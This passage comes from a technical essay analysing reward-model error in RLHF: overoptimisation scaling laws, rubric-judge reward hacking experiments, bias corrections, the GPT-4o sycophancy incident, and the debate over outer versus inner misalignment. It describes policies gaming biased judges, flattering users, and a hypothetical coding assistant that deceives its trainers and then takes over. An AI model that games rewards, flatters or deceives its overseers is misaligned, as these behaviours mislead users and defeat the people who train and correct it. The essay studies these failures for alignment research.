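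Proxy error and shift error also create a problem that the resistors do not, because both contain the overlap. Suppose that fitting error is zero and that the developer's uncertainties about the overlap, the rest of the proxy error and the rest of the shift error are independent. If the overlap has a variance of 6, standard deviations of 3 for proxy error and 4 for shift error imply a correlation of 6/(3 × 4) = 0.5. The combining formula gives 6.1, but that is the uncertainty of a sum that counts the overlap twice. Counting it once gives

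√(3² + 4² − 6) = 4.4

So correlation that comes only from the overlap reduces the margin below 5, its value for independent errors. Correlation between the parts that do not overlap, as when the same raters influence both, would increase the margin. A developer who knows the correlation but not its cause cannot tell whether to raise or lower the margin.

JCGM advises against counting the same component twice, and recommends removing correlations by treating a shared influence as a separate quantity, which here means estimating the overlap separately. Another solution is to use errors that add up to the total, such as the gap between the reward model and the raters and the gap between the raters and the truth, both measured on the new policy's outputs (0.60 and 0.24 in the chatbot example).

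The Guide also separates corrections from uncertainty. If experts found that raters overvalued the chatbot's new answers by 0.24 on average, the developer should subtract 0.24 and use the margin only for uncertainty about that figure. Enlarging the margin to cover a known bias would hide why the margin was larger. An unrecognised bias still adds to the error, but neither the correction nor the margin accounts for it.

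## Experiments that vary one error at a time

An experimenter can isolate each error by replacing human raters with a program or by adding a known fault to the reward, but a developer who relies on human raters cannot. If the labels are correct by definition, r_h equals u and only the reward model's own error remains. If the system trains directly on a biased judge's scores, r̂ equals r_h and only proxy error remains.

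### A reward model that stands in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels, so proxy error was zero. Gao and colleagues also shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero. Any later gap between the learned reward and the gold reward is therefore shift error. Coste and colleagues later tested ensembles, and also used a gold model to label the training data.

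They optimised against each learned reward with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold reward along the way. With d for √KL(π ‖ π_ref), the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

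Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25, and reaching it requires choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving b doubles the peak gain but quadruples the KL divergence needed to reach it. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), which is far more sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20.

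Larger reward models had a smaller b, and the trend was smooth enough to predict the peak for a new size. In reinforcement learning, the value of a hardly depended on size. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but a and b followed no clean trend. Collecting four times as much data helped, but going through the same data four times did not.

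A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between learned and gold reward. The optimisation method mattered more. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a margin for shift error that a developer calibrates on one method and states in KL would be wrong for the other.

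Gao and colleagues suggest that the two constants reflect different kinds of Goodhart effect. If the learned reward rises in proportion to distance, as c · d, then the shift error under best-of-n is

(c − a) · d + b · d²

*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* attributes the first term mainly to noise (regressional Goodhart) and the second to failures on unfamiliar outputs (extremal Goodhart). This would split shift error into two measurable parts. But the learned reward was not quite linear in d, and a reader questioned the separation in the paper's online discussion. One of the researchers replied that some regressional effects can be separated cleanly but "the rest is a bit blurry".

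The formula can also be used to estimate how much fresh labels help. If a developer covers the same distance in k rounds, training a new reward model before each one, and a and b stay the same, the gold reward is b · d · log k higher than with a single round. The term in a does not change, so on this account new labels reduce only the second part of the shift error.

The main limitation, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If a gold model had made the same mistake as the people giving that feedback, the fake grasp would have counted as a success in the experiment.

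### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Later work has filled in the missing trend for data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt, then

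true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K comes from an inequality that holds for every t > 0:

true gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives σ√(2K). M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data carry no information about any others. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, one for each relevant answer.

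More data raises this ceiling very slowly. With p = 0.01, the ceiling is 4.2σ for 300,000 comparisons and 4.7σ for 3 million. Increasing KL divergence beyond about log(pM) cannot raise the ceiling, and it means the policy can exploit the reward model's errors more.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached was almost exactly linear in √log M. For the smallest reward model, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57% for M. Only the two larger reward models gave clear evidence against the fit in log M.

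A developer could use this result to limit shift without observing u, since it requires only the number of comparisons and a rough estimate of p. But, like PET's guarantee, the result treats whatever the labels follow as the true reward. The trend held when the researchers randomly reversed a third of the labels, but they did not test human preferences, policy training or a bias shared by all the labels.

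*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the shape of the reinforcement learning curve also fits results from methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the curves alone are weak evidence about the mechanism.

### Moving the prompts and the answers separately

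Optimisation changes a policy's answers but not the prompts, while in deployment the prompts can change too. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed each separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested an early open reward model on summaries that people had compared in English, then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, keeping the original human choices as the labels. Calibration error here is the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

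| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did, and it made the model overconfident. If a good summary remains good in translation, the raters' judgement is the same in every row, and the lost accuracy is entirely due to the reward model.

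To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words. When they changed only a few words of the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy changes confidence fell as well, and calibration became better than on the original text. So the model was least trustworthy on answers that were slightly unfamiliar. (The heavy changes are hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether raters would still have preferred the same summary once both were mostly nonsense.)

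They also tried to detect the shift from the reward scores alone, using

energy = −log(exp(r̂₁) + exp(r̂₂))

where r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the scores of the two answers. A high energy counts as unfamiliar. Given one translated and one original example, this picked out the translated one 73% of the time when the answers had changed and 63% of the time when the prompts had, against 50% for guessing.

The detector is a poor fit for optimised outputs because a high reward lowers the energy. In the chatbot example, a plain answer paired with a flattering one has an energy of −1.60. Pairing the plain answer with the strange one, which the reward model scores at 1.5, gives an energy of −1.97, so the pair looks more familiar even though no rater ever saw the strange answer.

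### Judges that face a moving policy

More recent measurements suggest that error on a fixed test set is a weak guide to error after a distribution shift. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained strong reward models on a weaker model's labels. These reward models could appear successful on held-out data from the same distribution and still fail on other preference datasets. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found that nearly all the published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. In one exception, the share of wrong answers a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger.

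*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the error over the course of training. Each prompt had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good medical answer should mention. A language model judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the policy trained on the resulting score. Here r_h is the score the rubric gives when applied correctly, and r̂ is the training judge's score. The paper relied on a panel of three stronger models to apply the rubric correctly.

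They kept the rubrics fixed and changed the judge. Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited an answer in about 10% of its decisions on medical criteria. During training, they looked at the criteria that the judge had only just begun to credit and counted those that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. (*Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that changing the judge under a fixed rubric changes the policy that results.)

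Mahmoud and colleagues then tested the rubrics themselves. They asked the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the model it started from, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, and very little penalised errors or padding. r_h rose while u fell, so this is the overlap term, which the stronger judge did not remove. The panel's own tastes could affect both comparisons.

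They also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less probable the same answers are when the rubric is hidden. This difference tracked the panel's rubric score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and in training with the weak judge it showed roughly when to stop. But the difference follows the rubric score, so with the stronger judge it kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when it judged without the rubric.

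### Adding a known bias to the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the gold-reward design. Their testbed, CHERRL, uses one judge to score an answer against a rubric and a second judge to look for a single irrelevant feature. The policy trains on

r̂ = r_h = u + 0.5 · b

where the first judge's score stands in for u, and b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The system trains on the biased score itself, so there is no reward model to extrapolate badly. All the error is proxy error, and it equals half the share of outputs that contain the feature.

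They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, with four biases on each. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the average error reached about 0.1 and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs. The odds ratio in the table, calculated from the first 60 steps, is above 1 if answers with the feature were more likely than others to do the task well. The last column gives the final score on a benchmark for the same kind of task. Training without a bias scored 33.3 for VerInstruct and 47.4 for HealthBench.

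| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploited from step | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | – | Not exploited | – |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
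| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | A fixed format | – | Not exploited | – |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers. This makes sense, since training on the task then makes the feature more common before the bonus has had much effect, but the pattern comes from only six runs. Self-praise took longest to appear on both datasets, yet it led to the lowest scores.

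Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy missed two of the biases because those features are rare in the relevant dataset. Few people, for example, end a set of instructions with a blessing. They did not test this directly, but a calculation supports it. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies a feature's odds by exp(10), about 22,000. If one answer in a thousand has the feature before training, the ideal policy produces it 96% of the time, and proxy error is 0.48. If one in a million has it, the share is 2% and proxy error is 0.01. An actual training run may produce the rare feature even less often, because it can reinforce only what it has sampled. Yet in both cases the judge has the same bias, and the average error before training is close to zero.

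*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found similar results on arithmetic tasks. It added systematic errors to a checker and found that the initial error rate did not fully explain what happened in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage tracked the advantage a policy gains from triggering the error, multiplied by how often the policy initially triggers it. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The policy did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time the trigger was present.

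The size of the bonus had less influence on how fast exploitation spread once it had begun. Wang and colleagues tried bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. The model discovered the bias sooner with a larger bonus, but the format bias always took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the outputs they tracked. They attribute this to the difficulty of producing the required format. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Knowing the exact size of a judge's bias would therefore not be enough for a developer to decide how large a margin to set for a given length of training.

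### Correcting one bias can enlarge another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer finds a bias in a reward model and subtracts it. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against an established reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, to counter the usual bias toward long answers. They used four random seeds for each value of λ.

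| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

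Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation had moved from length to confidence. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and a length penalty discourages hedging. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and a strong penalty might also harm answers directly by cutting out useful working. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than of how it did so.

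A simple model illustrates the proposed route. Suppose length and confidence each have mean 0 and variance 1 across the starting policy's answers, and their correlation is −0.5 because hedging makes answers longer. The learned reward is length plus confidence, the true value depends on neither, and β = 1. If both features are normally distributed, the exponential formula for the optimised policy implies that optimisation shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward.

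| Learned reward | Average length | Average confidence | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length + confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Confidence only | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Before the correction, each bias accounts for half of the overestimate of 1.0. Removing the reward for length leaves the overestimate at 1.0, because each feature had limited how far the policy moved towards the other, and the policy now moves twice as far towards confidence. A developer who kept a margin of 0.5 for confidence, because its weight in the reward had not changed, would cover only half of the overestimate. A margin measured before a correction therefore applies only to the old reward and the policy it produced.

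A developer also cannot rely on the usual test data to see whether a correction has worked. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases with the same learned reward, corrected reward, true value and features on the test data. In the first case the correction succeeds, in the second it succeeds but strengthens a different bias, in the third it replaces one bias with another and gains nothing, and in the fourth it goes too far and lowers the true value. A developer who knew u perfectly on the test data still could not tell the four cases apart.

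The four cases differ only in their starting policy, so the proof requires test data from a source other than that policy, as benchmark data usually are. A developer who tested the starting policy's own answers could in principle weight each one by exp(r̂/β), using the corrected reward, to predict the result of ideal optimisation. This prediction would have the same sampling problem as the correlated-proxies bound.

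Published corrections show the same problem. One method reduced the average correlation between reward and answer length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04, measured over the pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five corrected models favoured short answers. In three of them, this preference was stronger than the original dependence on length. In one test on school mathematics, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

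### Which measurements need the true objective

The experiments differ in what someone has to know about the outputs of the new policy.

| What to measure | What it requires on the new outputs |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity, or distance from the starting policy | No labels |
| Growth in the reward model's or judge's own error | r_h, from the same raters or a careful reading of the same rubric |
| Proxy error from one known bias | A way to detect the biased feature, and the size of the bias |
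| Total proxy error, including the overlap | r_h and u |
| Whether a correction improved the policy | u under the old and the new policy |
| Whether it strengthened another bias | The other features that might have changed, under both policies |

The researchers can measure a bias's contribution in CHERRL because they added the bias themselves and know its size. A developer with an ordinary reward would first have to discover the bias. Wang and colleagues built a detection agent that uses only the prompts, rubrics, outputs and combined scores. It detected exploitation in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each sampled step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

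Most of these experiments used another model's score as u. Researchers can consult such a score as often as they like, but the model's biases become part of what the experiment treats as true. The arithmetic tasks, trivia questions and multiple-choice questions have answer keys instead. The length penalty's downside showed up on the trivia questions but not on the multiple-choice ones.

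## Attributing a failure to one error or the other

Researchers who plant a bias in a judge know which error they have created, but when a deployed system misbehaves, someone has to determine whether the feedback was wrong or the system relied on good feedback in situations where it no longer applied. AI safety researchers argue about this under the names outer and inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, the training signal rewards something other than what the designers want. In inner misalignment, the signal is right but the trained system pursues something else. If well-informed people classify the same failure differently, a developer cannot use a record of past failures to determine how large a margin each error needs.

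### The coding assistant with perfect feedback

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind active inverse reward design, tested the distinction with a story about a coding assistant. The assistant proposes changes to a program and earns a reward when human programmers find a change useful and merge it. During training, the programmers judge every change correctly. After deployment, the assistant builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging changes that only add useless print statements. A second version adds that the assistant knew it was in training and wrote useful changes to win trust while planning to take over.

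Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about both versions. Most called the short version outer misalignment, and almost all called the longer one inner misalignment. But the longer version only adds detail to the same story, so if it describes inner misalignment, the short version must either describe inner misalignment too or be ambiguous.

Shah went through three ways of making the classification precise. One of these, an objective-based classification, compares the ideal objective in the designers' heads, the design objective they used, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is outer misalignment, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is inner misalignment. But the design objective could be either how useful a programmer judges a change to be or whether a programmer merges it.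 These agreed in every training case and differ only on the farm. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to a forced merge whose true value is 0. If r_h is the programmer's free judgement, r_h is 0 and the whole error lies between the reward model and the feedback. If r_h is the click on the merge button, r_h is 1 and the whole error is proxy error. Defining r_h as the score the feedback process would give "if asked" doesn't settle the case unless the definition also specifies how the asking is done.

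This problem doesn't arise in simple games, because their reward is a program that returns a score in any situation. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent earned a high reward by going round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course, so the failure is clearly outer. The failure in CoinRun is clearly inner, because agents trained with the coin at the end of each level kept running to the end after researchers moved the coin, and earned no reward for it.

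A reader of Shah's essay pointed out that developers can often query the reward model or the raters to find out what reward they would have given. The reader objected to classifying a failure by that reward, because a reward nobody gave during training had no influence on the system. Shah agreed. The objection is sound for assigning blame, but a developer setting a discount can use the answer to judge whether new labels would help. New labels can correct the reward model if raters would reject the farm's output, but they don't help if raters would approve it.

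The generalisation-based classification depends only on what happened in training. A failure is outer if the feedback on the training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the system generalised badly from it. This fits the available remedies better, since a developer can respond to an outer failure by improving the feedback and to an inner failure by diversifying the training data. But the classification requires a definition of good feedback. If it means rewarding good outputs, both versions of the story are inner failures. If it means rewarding good outputs produced for the right reasons, the longer version becomes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded changes that the assistant wrote to deceive them. The short version becomes ambiguous, because it leaves out the assistant's reasons.

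These two classifications correspond to splitting the total gap by source and by place. In the chatbot example, the objective-based one would attribute 0.24 of the final gap to the feedback, while the generalisation-based one would attribute only 0.12 to it because it leaves the overlap out of the feedback's share.

### Defences of the distinction

In the discussion of Shah's essay, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, defended the distinction for rewards that depend only on external behaviour. He calls a failure outer if someone can point to a moment in training when the system acted against the programmers' intention and still got a reward, and inner otherwise. Nobody can point to such a moment in either version of the story, so he calls both inner. Shah replied that this is the generalisation-based classification with one particular definition of good feedback. He accepted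 that it is meaningful but doubted that it is useful, because most failures are mixtures and the test sets no threshold for how many bad rewards make a failure outer.

Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026) calls such rewards "behaviorist" and counts winning at chess or balancing a pole among them. A reward that also depends on what the system is thinking, for instance through a tool that reads its internal states, can break the classification. Byrnes's defence covers behaviour-only rewards, but he hopes developers will abandon them because he expects them to make advanced AI badly misaligned.

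Even for behaviour-only rewards, the test can be hard to apply. Byrnes lists the ambiguity between a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying as an inner problem. If the system never told an undetected lie in training, both penalties fit the record equally well and the feedback contained no mistakes. But if the raters missed some lies, they rewarded bad behaviour and the failure is outer. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to know whether the raters missed any lies.

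Byrnes also describes a case where better inner alignment is harmful. A system of the kind he studies learns to estimate how much reward each plan will bring, and inner alignment means that these estimates are accurate. Perfectly accurate estimates would give a very high value to seizing control of the reward signal, so an update towards them would improve inner alignment by definition, yet no designer would want it. He concludes that the distinction between inner and outer alignment is an excellent starting point, but that developers should not expect two unrelated solutions. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes the two failures in terms of updates. Goal misgeneralisation (inner misalignment) occurs when training fails to update the system's desires, and specification gaming (outer misalignment) occurs when training updates them and makes them worse.

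Classifying a failure by its cause avoids having to decide what the reward would have been after deployment. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) starts with a classification that depends on that reward, then notes that after a large change of environment there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward. Ngo therefore suggests asking whether the misbehaviour came mainly from incorrect training rewards or from inductive biases, the tendencies that make a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. One could measure this by how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour, perhaps with methods that trace an output back to the training examples responsible for it. The failure is outer if correcting a few examples would have been enough, and inner if even large changes to the rewards would have made little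 difference.

Shah regards this root-cause classification as an improvement but doubts that most failures have a single root cause. Ngo acknowledges that the measurement would also change with technology. If developers learn to reward a system's internal activations as well as its actions, they could prevent more failures by changing the rewards, and those failures would then count as outer.

Shah concludes that the distinction is useful for planning but misleading for classifying failures. Developers might define good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then search for new situations where the system acts badly so they can add them to training. They can do all of this without deciding what to call a failure. He would rather people talked about feedback quality and the distribution of the data. This leaves room for two measurements, provided each has a stated procedure, but gives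 little support to margins calibrated on incidents labelled "outer" or "inner".

### A reward that looked predictive

The coding assistant leaves open what the programmers would have thought. An example by the economist Joshua Gans, in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, is small enough to compute in full. The learned reward is

r̂ = α · u + (1 − α) · s

where u is the probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward, and α is the weight on the truth, here 0.6. (The paper's main text calls this a two-point example, but it has three answers.)

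| Answer | Share before training | u | s | r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Across the starting policy's answers, r̂ and u correlate at 0.88, so the reward would pass an ordinary check. Yet the worst answer scores highest, by 0.02. The exponential formula for the optimised policy shows what happens as the KL coefficient β falls.

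| β | Good | Fair | Hack | Average r̂ | Average u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces fair answers with good ones. Once β drops below about 0.008, the policy is worse than the starting policy.

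Gans explains the reversal by splitting the policy's weight on answers of true value u into two factors. One is exp(αu/β), which favours good answers. The other is the average of exp((1 − α)s/β) among answers with that true value. If the spurious feature were equally common at every u, the second factor would cancel, and training would optimise true value a little less strongly. In the example, the true value favours the good answer over the hack by a factor of exp(0.30/β), while the spurious feature favours the hack by a factor of exp(0.32/β). The difference hardly matters until β is small.

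To classify the loss, r̂ first has to be on the same scale as u. Stretching and shifting it to match u on the good and fair answers gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.943. The only remaining error is 0.543 on the hack. The average gap is 0.011 before training and 0.543 in the limit of strong optimisation, so the shift error is 0.532. The proxy error depends on how the raters would score the hack, which the example does not specify.

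| Raters' score for the hack | Proxy error | Overlap | Growth in the reward model's own error | Shift error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.943 | 0.543 | 0.532 | 0 | 0.532 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.532 | 0.532 |

If the raters like the spurious feature as much as the reward model does, the whole final gap is proxy error. If they would have recognized the hack, none of the gap is proxy error, and the reward model extrapolated badly. The policy, the learned reward and the fall in true value from 0.743 to 0.4 are the same in both rows. Gans uses both descriptions. He discusses the problem under the heading of reward misspecification but traces the harm to a difference between the preference data and deployment, which he calls a standard distribution shift.

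A developer could find out which row applies here by asking the raters. Only about 40 of every 1,000 random pairs would include the hack, so selecting such pairs deliberately would be better. New labels would fix the reward only in the lower row. A larger β, which Gans advises when the reward may be misspecified, helps in both rows.

### What OpenAI's two accounts establish

OpenAI published two explanations of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April, attributes the problem to the target, saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The longer account of 2 May describes several changes made together, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment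 was that they may have caused the problem in combination.

The new signal rewarded the kinds of answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly.

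A biased signal can be harmless at one weight and harmful at another. Suppose flattery raises the user-feedback score by 0.5 and lowers the primary score by 0.2, and the total reward gives user feedback a weight of w and the primary score a weight of 1 − w. Flattery raises the total reward when 0.5w exceeds 0.2(1 − w), which happens once w passes 2/7, or about 29%. Below that weight, the primary signal outweighs the bias in user feedback, so the bias has no visible effect. Above it, the policy learns to flatter, and one could blame either the biased signal or the choice of weight.

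Before release, the update generally did well on offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, including those that tested behaviour. It also did well in A/B tests, which compared it with the old version on a small number of users. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though their explicit concerns were about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because the users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

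The A/B tests give some evidence about which error occurred. They relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the judges of the new outputs were the same kind of people whose ratings had shaped the reward. Their approval suggests that the learned reward was still close to users' own judgments, which points away from the reward model's own error and towards proxy error. This evidence is thin, because OpenAI reports that the results were positive but not whether users liked the answers as much as the learned reward had predicted.

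The first account's emphasis on time could also mean that users enjoyed the first few flattering answers and grew tired of them later. If the feedback process is the thumbs-up itself, the failure is a proxy error, because the rating doesn't capture later regret. But if the designers meant to learn from long-term users' opinions, the early ratings were an unrepresentative sample of the right feedback, and the failure looks more like a distribution shift.

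To measure how much each error contributed, OpenAI would need answers from the old and new models to the same prompts. Each answer would need a learned reward, fresh user ratings, and a score from experts who had enough time and applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Since the total reward combined several signals, OpenAI would have to repeat this for each signal, and compare the primary signal with whatever feedback it came from.

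To divide the blame by cause, OpenAI would have to run a different experiment, retraining the model with some of the changes left out. With three changes, a full comparison needs eight versions of the model. Even complete results might not give a unique answer. Suppose that 10% of answers are flattering with neither of two changes, 12% with either one alone, and 40% with both. Whichever change is added first accounts for 2 percentage points, and the other accounts for 28. Averaging over the two orders assigns 15 points to each, but other rules for sharing the blame would fit the data equally well.

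### Behaviour does not reveal its own errors

The expert judgements in that comparison stand in for u, and no number of user ratings could replace them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this limit. They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. They generously assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

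Their first theorem shows that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. Even complete knowledge of what people do therefore does not rule out any hypothesis about what they want.

Applied to raters, the theorem means that labels alone cannot measure proxy error. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a plain one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a lead of 0.85 in r_h. Write Δu for the flattering answer's true lead, k for how closely raters' choices follow true value, and b for their bias towards flattery, so that

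lead in r_h = k · Δu + b

| Explanation | k | Δu | b | Proxy error in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery is better and raters judge well | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattery is worse but sways the raters | 1 | −0.80 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Flattery is worse and raters reliably pick the worse answer | −1 | −0.85 | 0 | 1.70 |

A million more labels would fix the 0.85 more precisely and leave all three explanations standing.

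The better-known ambiguities in learning a reward, apart from its arbitrary zero point and scale, disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even then, because the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Drawing on earlier work about corrupted rewards, they note that whatever an AI does while this ambiguity is unresolved, under some possible reward it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

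The usual response to such results is to prefer simple explanations. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and finds that this preference favours the wrong explanations. Any explanation has to generate the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour. Several absurd explanations come close to that minimum. One is that the person wants nothing and just acts this way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to perform exactly the actions they perform. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and always chooses badly, as in the last row of the table.

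A realistic account of a person is probably longer, since it has to record the size of every bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. An accurate planner would have to include that effect and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

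An appendix applies the same framework to manipulation, which bears on the coding assistant. When an AI takes control of what people do, their new behaviour could mean either that they are still rational and now want what they are doing, or that they want what they always wanted and the AI has overridden their choices. The merges on the farm do not show that the programmers object to them, so treating those merges as coerced, and therefore not as feedback, requires an assumption about what people want.

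### Assumptions that would be enough

People often agree when they guess each other's wishes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In the formula above, an assumption is enough if it fixes k and b, because Δu then follows from the labels.

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they make random mistakes but no systematic ones. Then b is zero, k is positive, and the labels give the right ranking. Ordinary reward modelling and inverse reward design both rely on this assumption. It is sufficient, but it is false when raters share a bias, and relying on it then means counting every repeated mistake as a preference.

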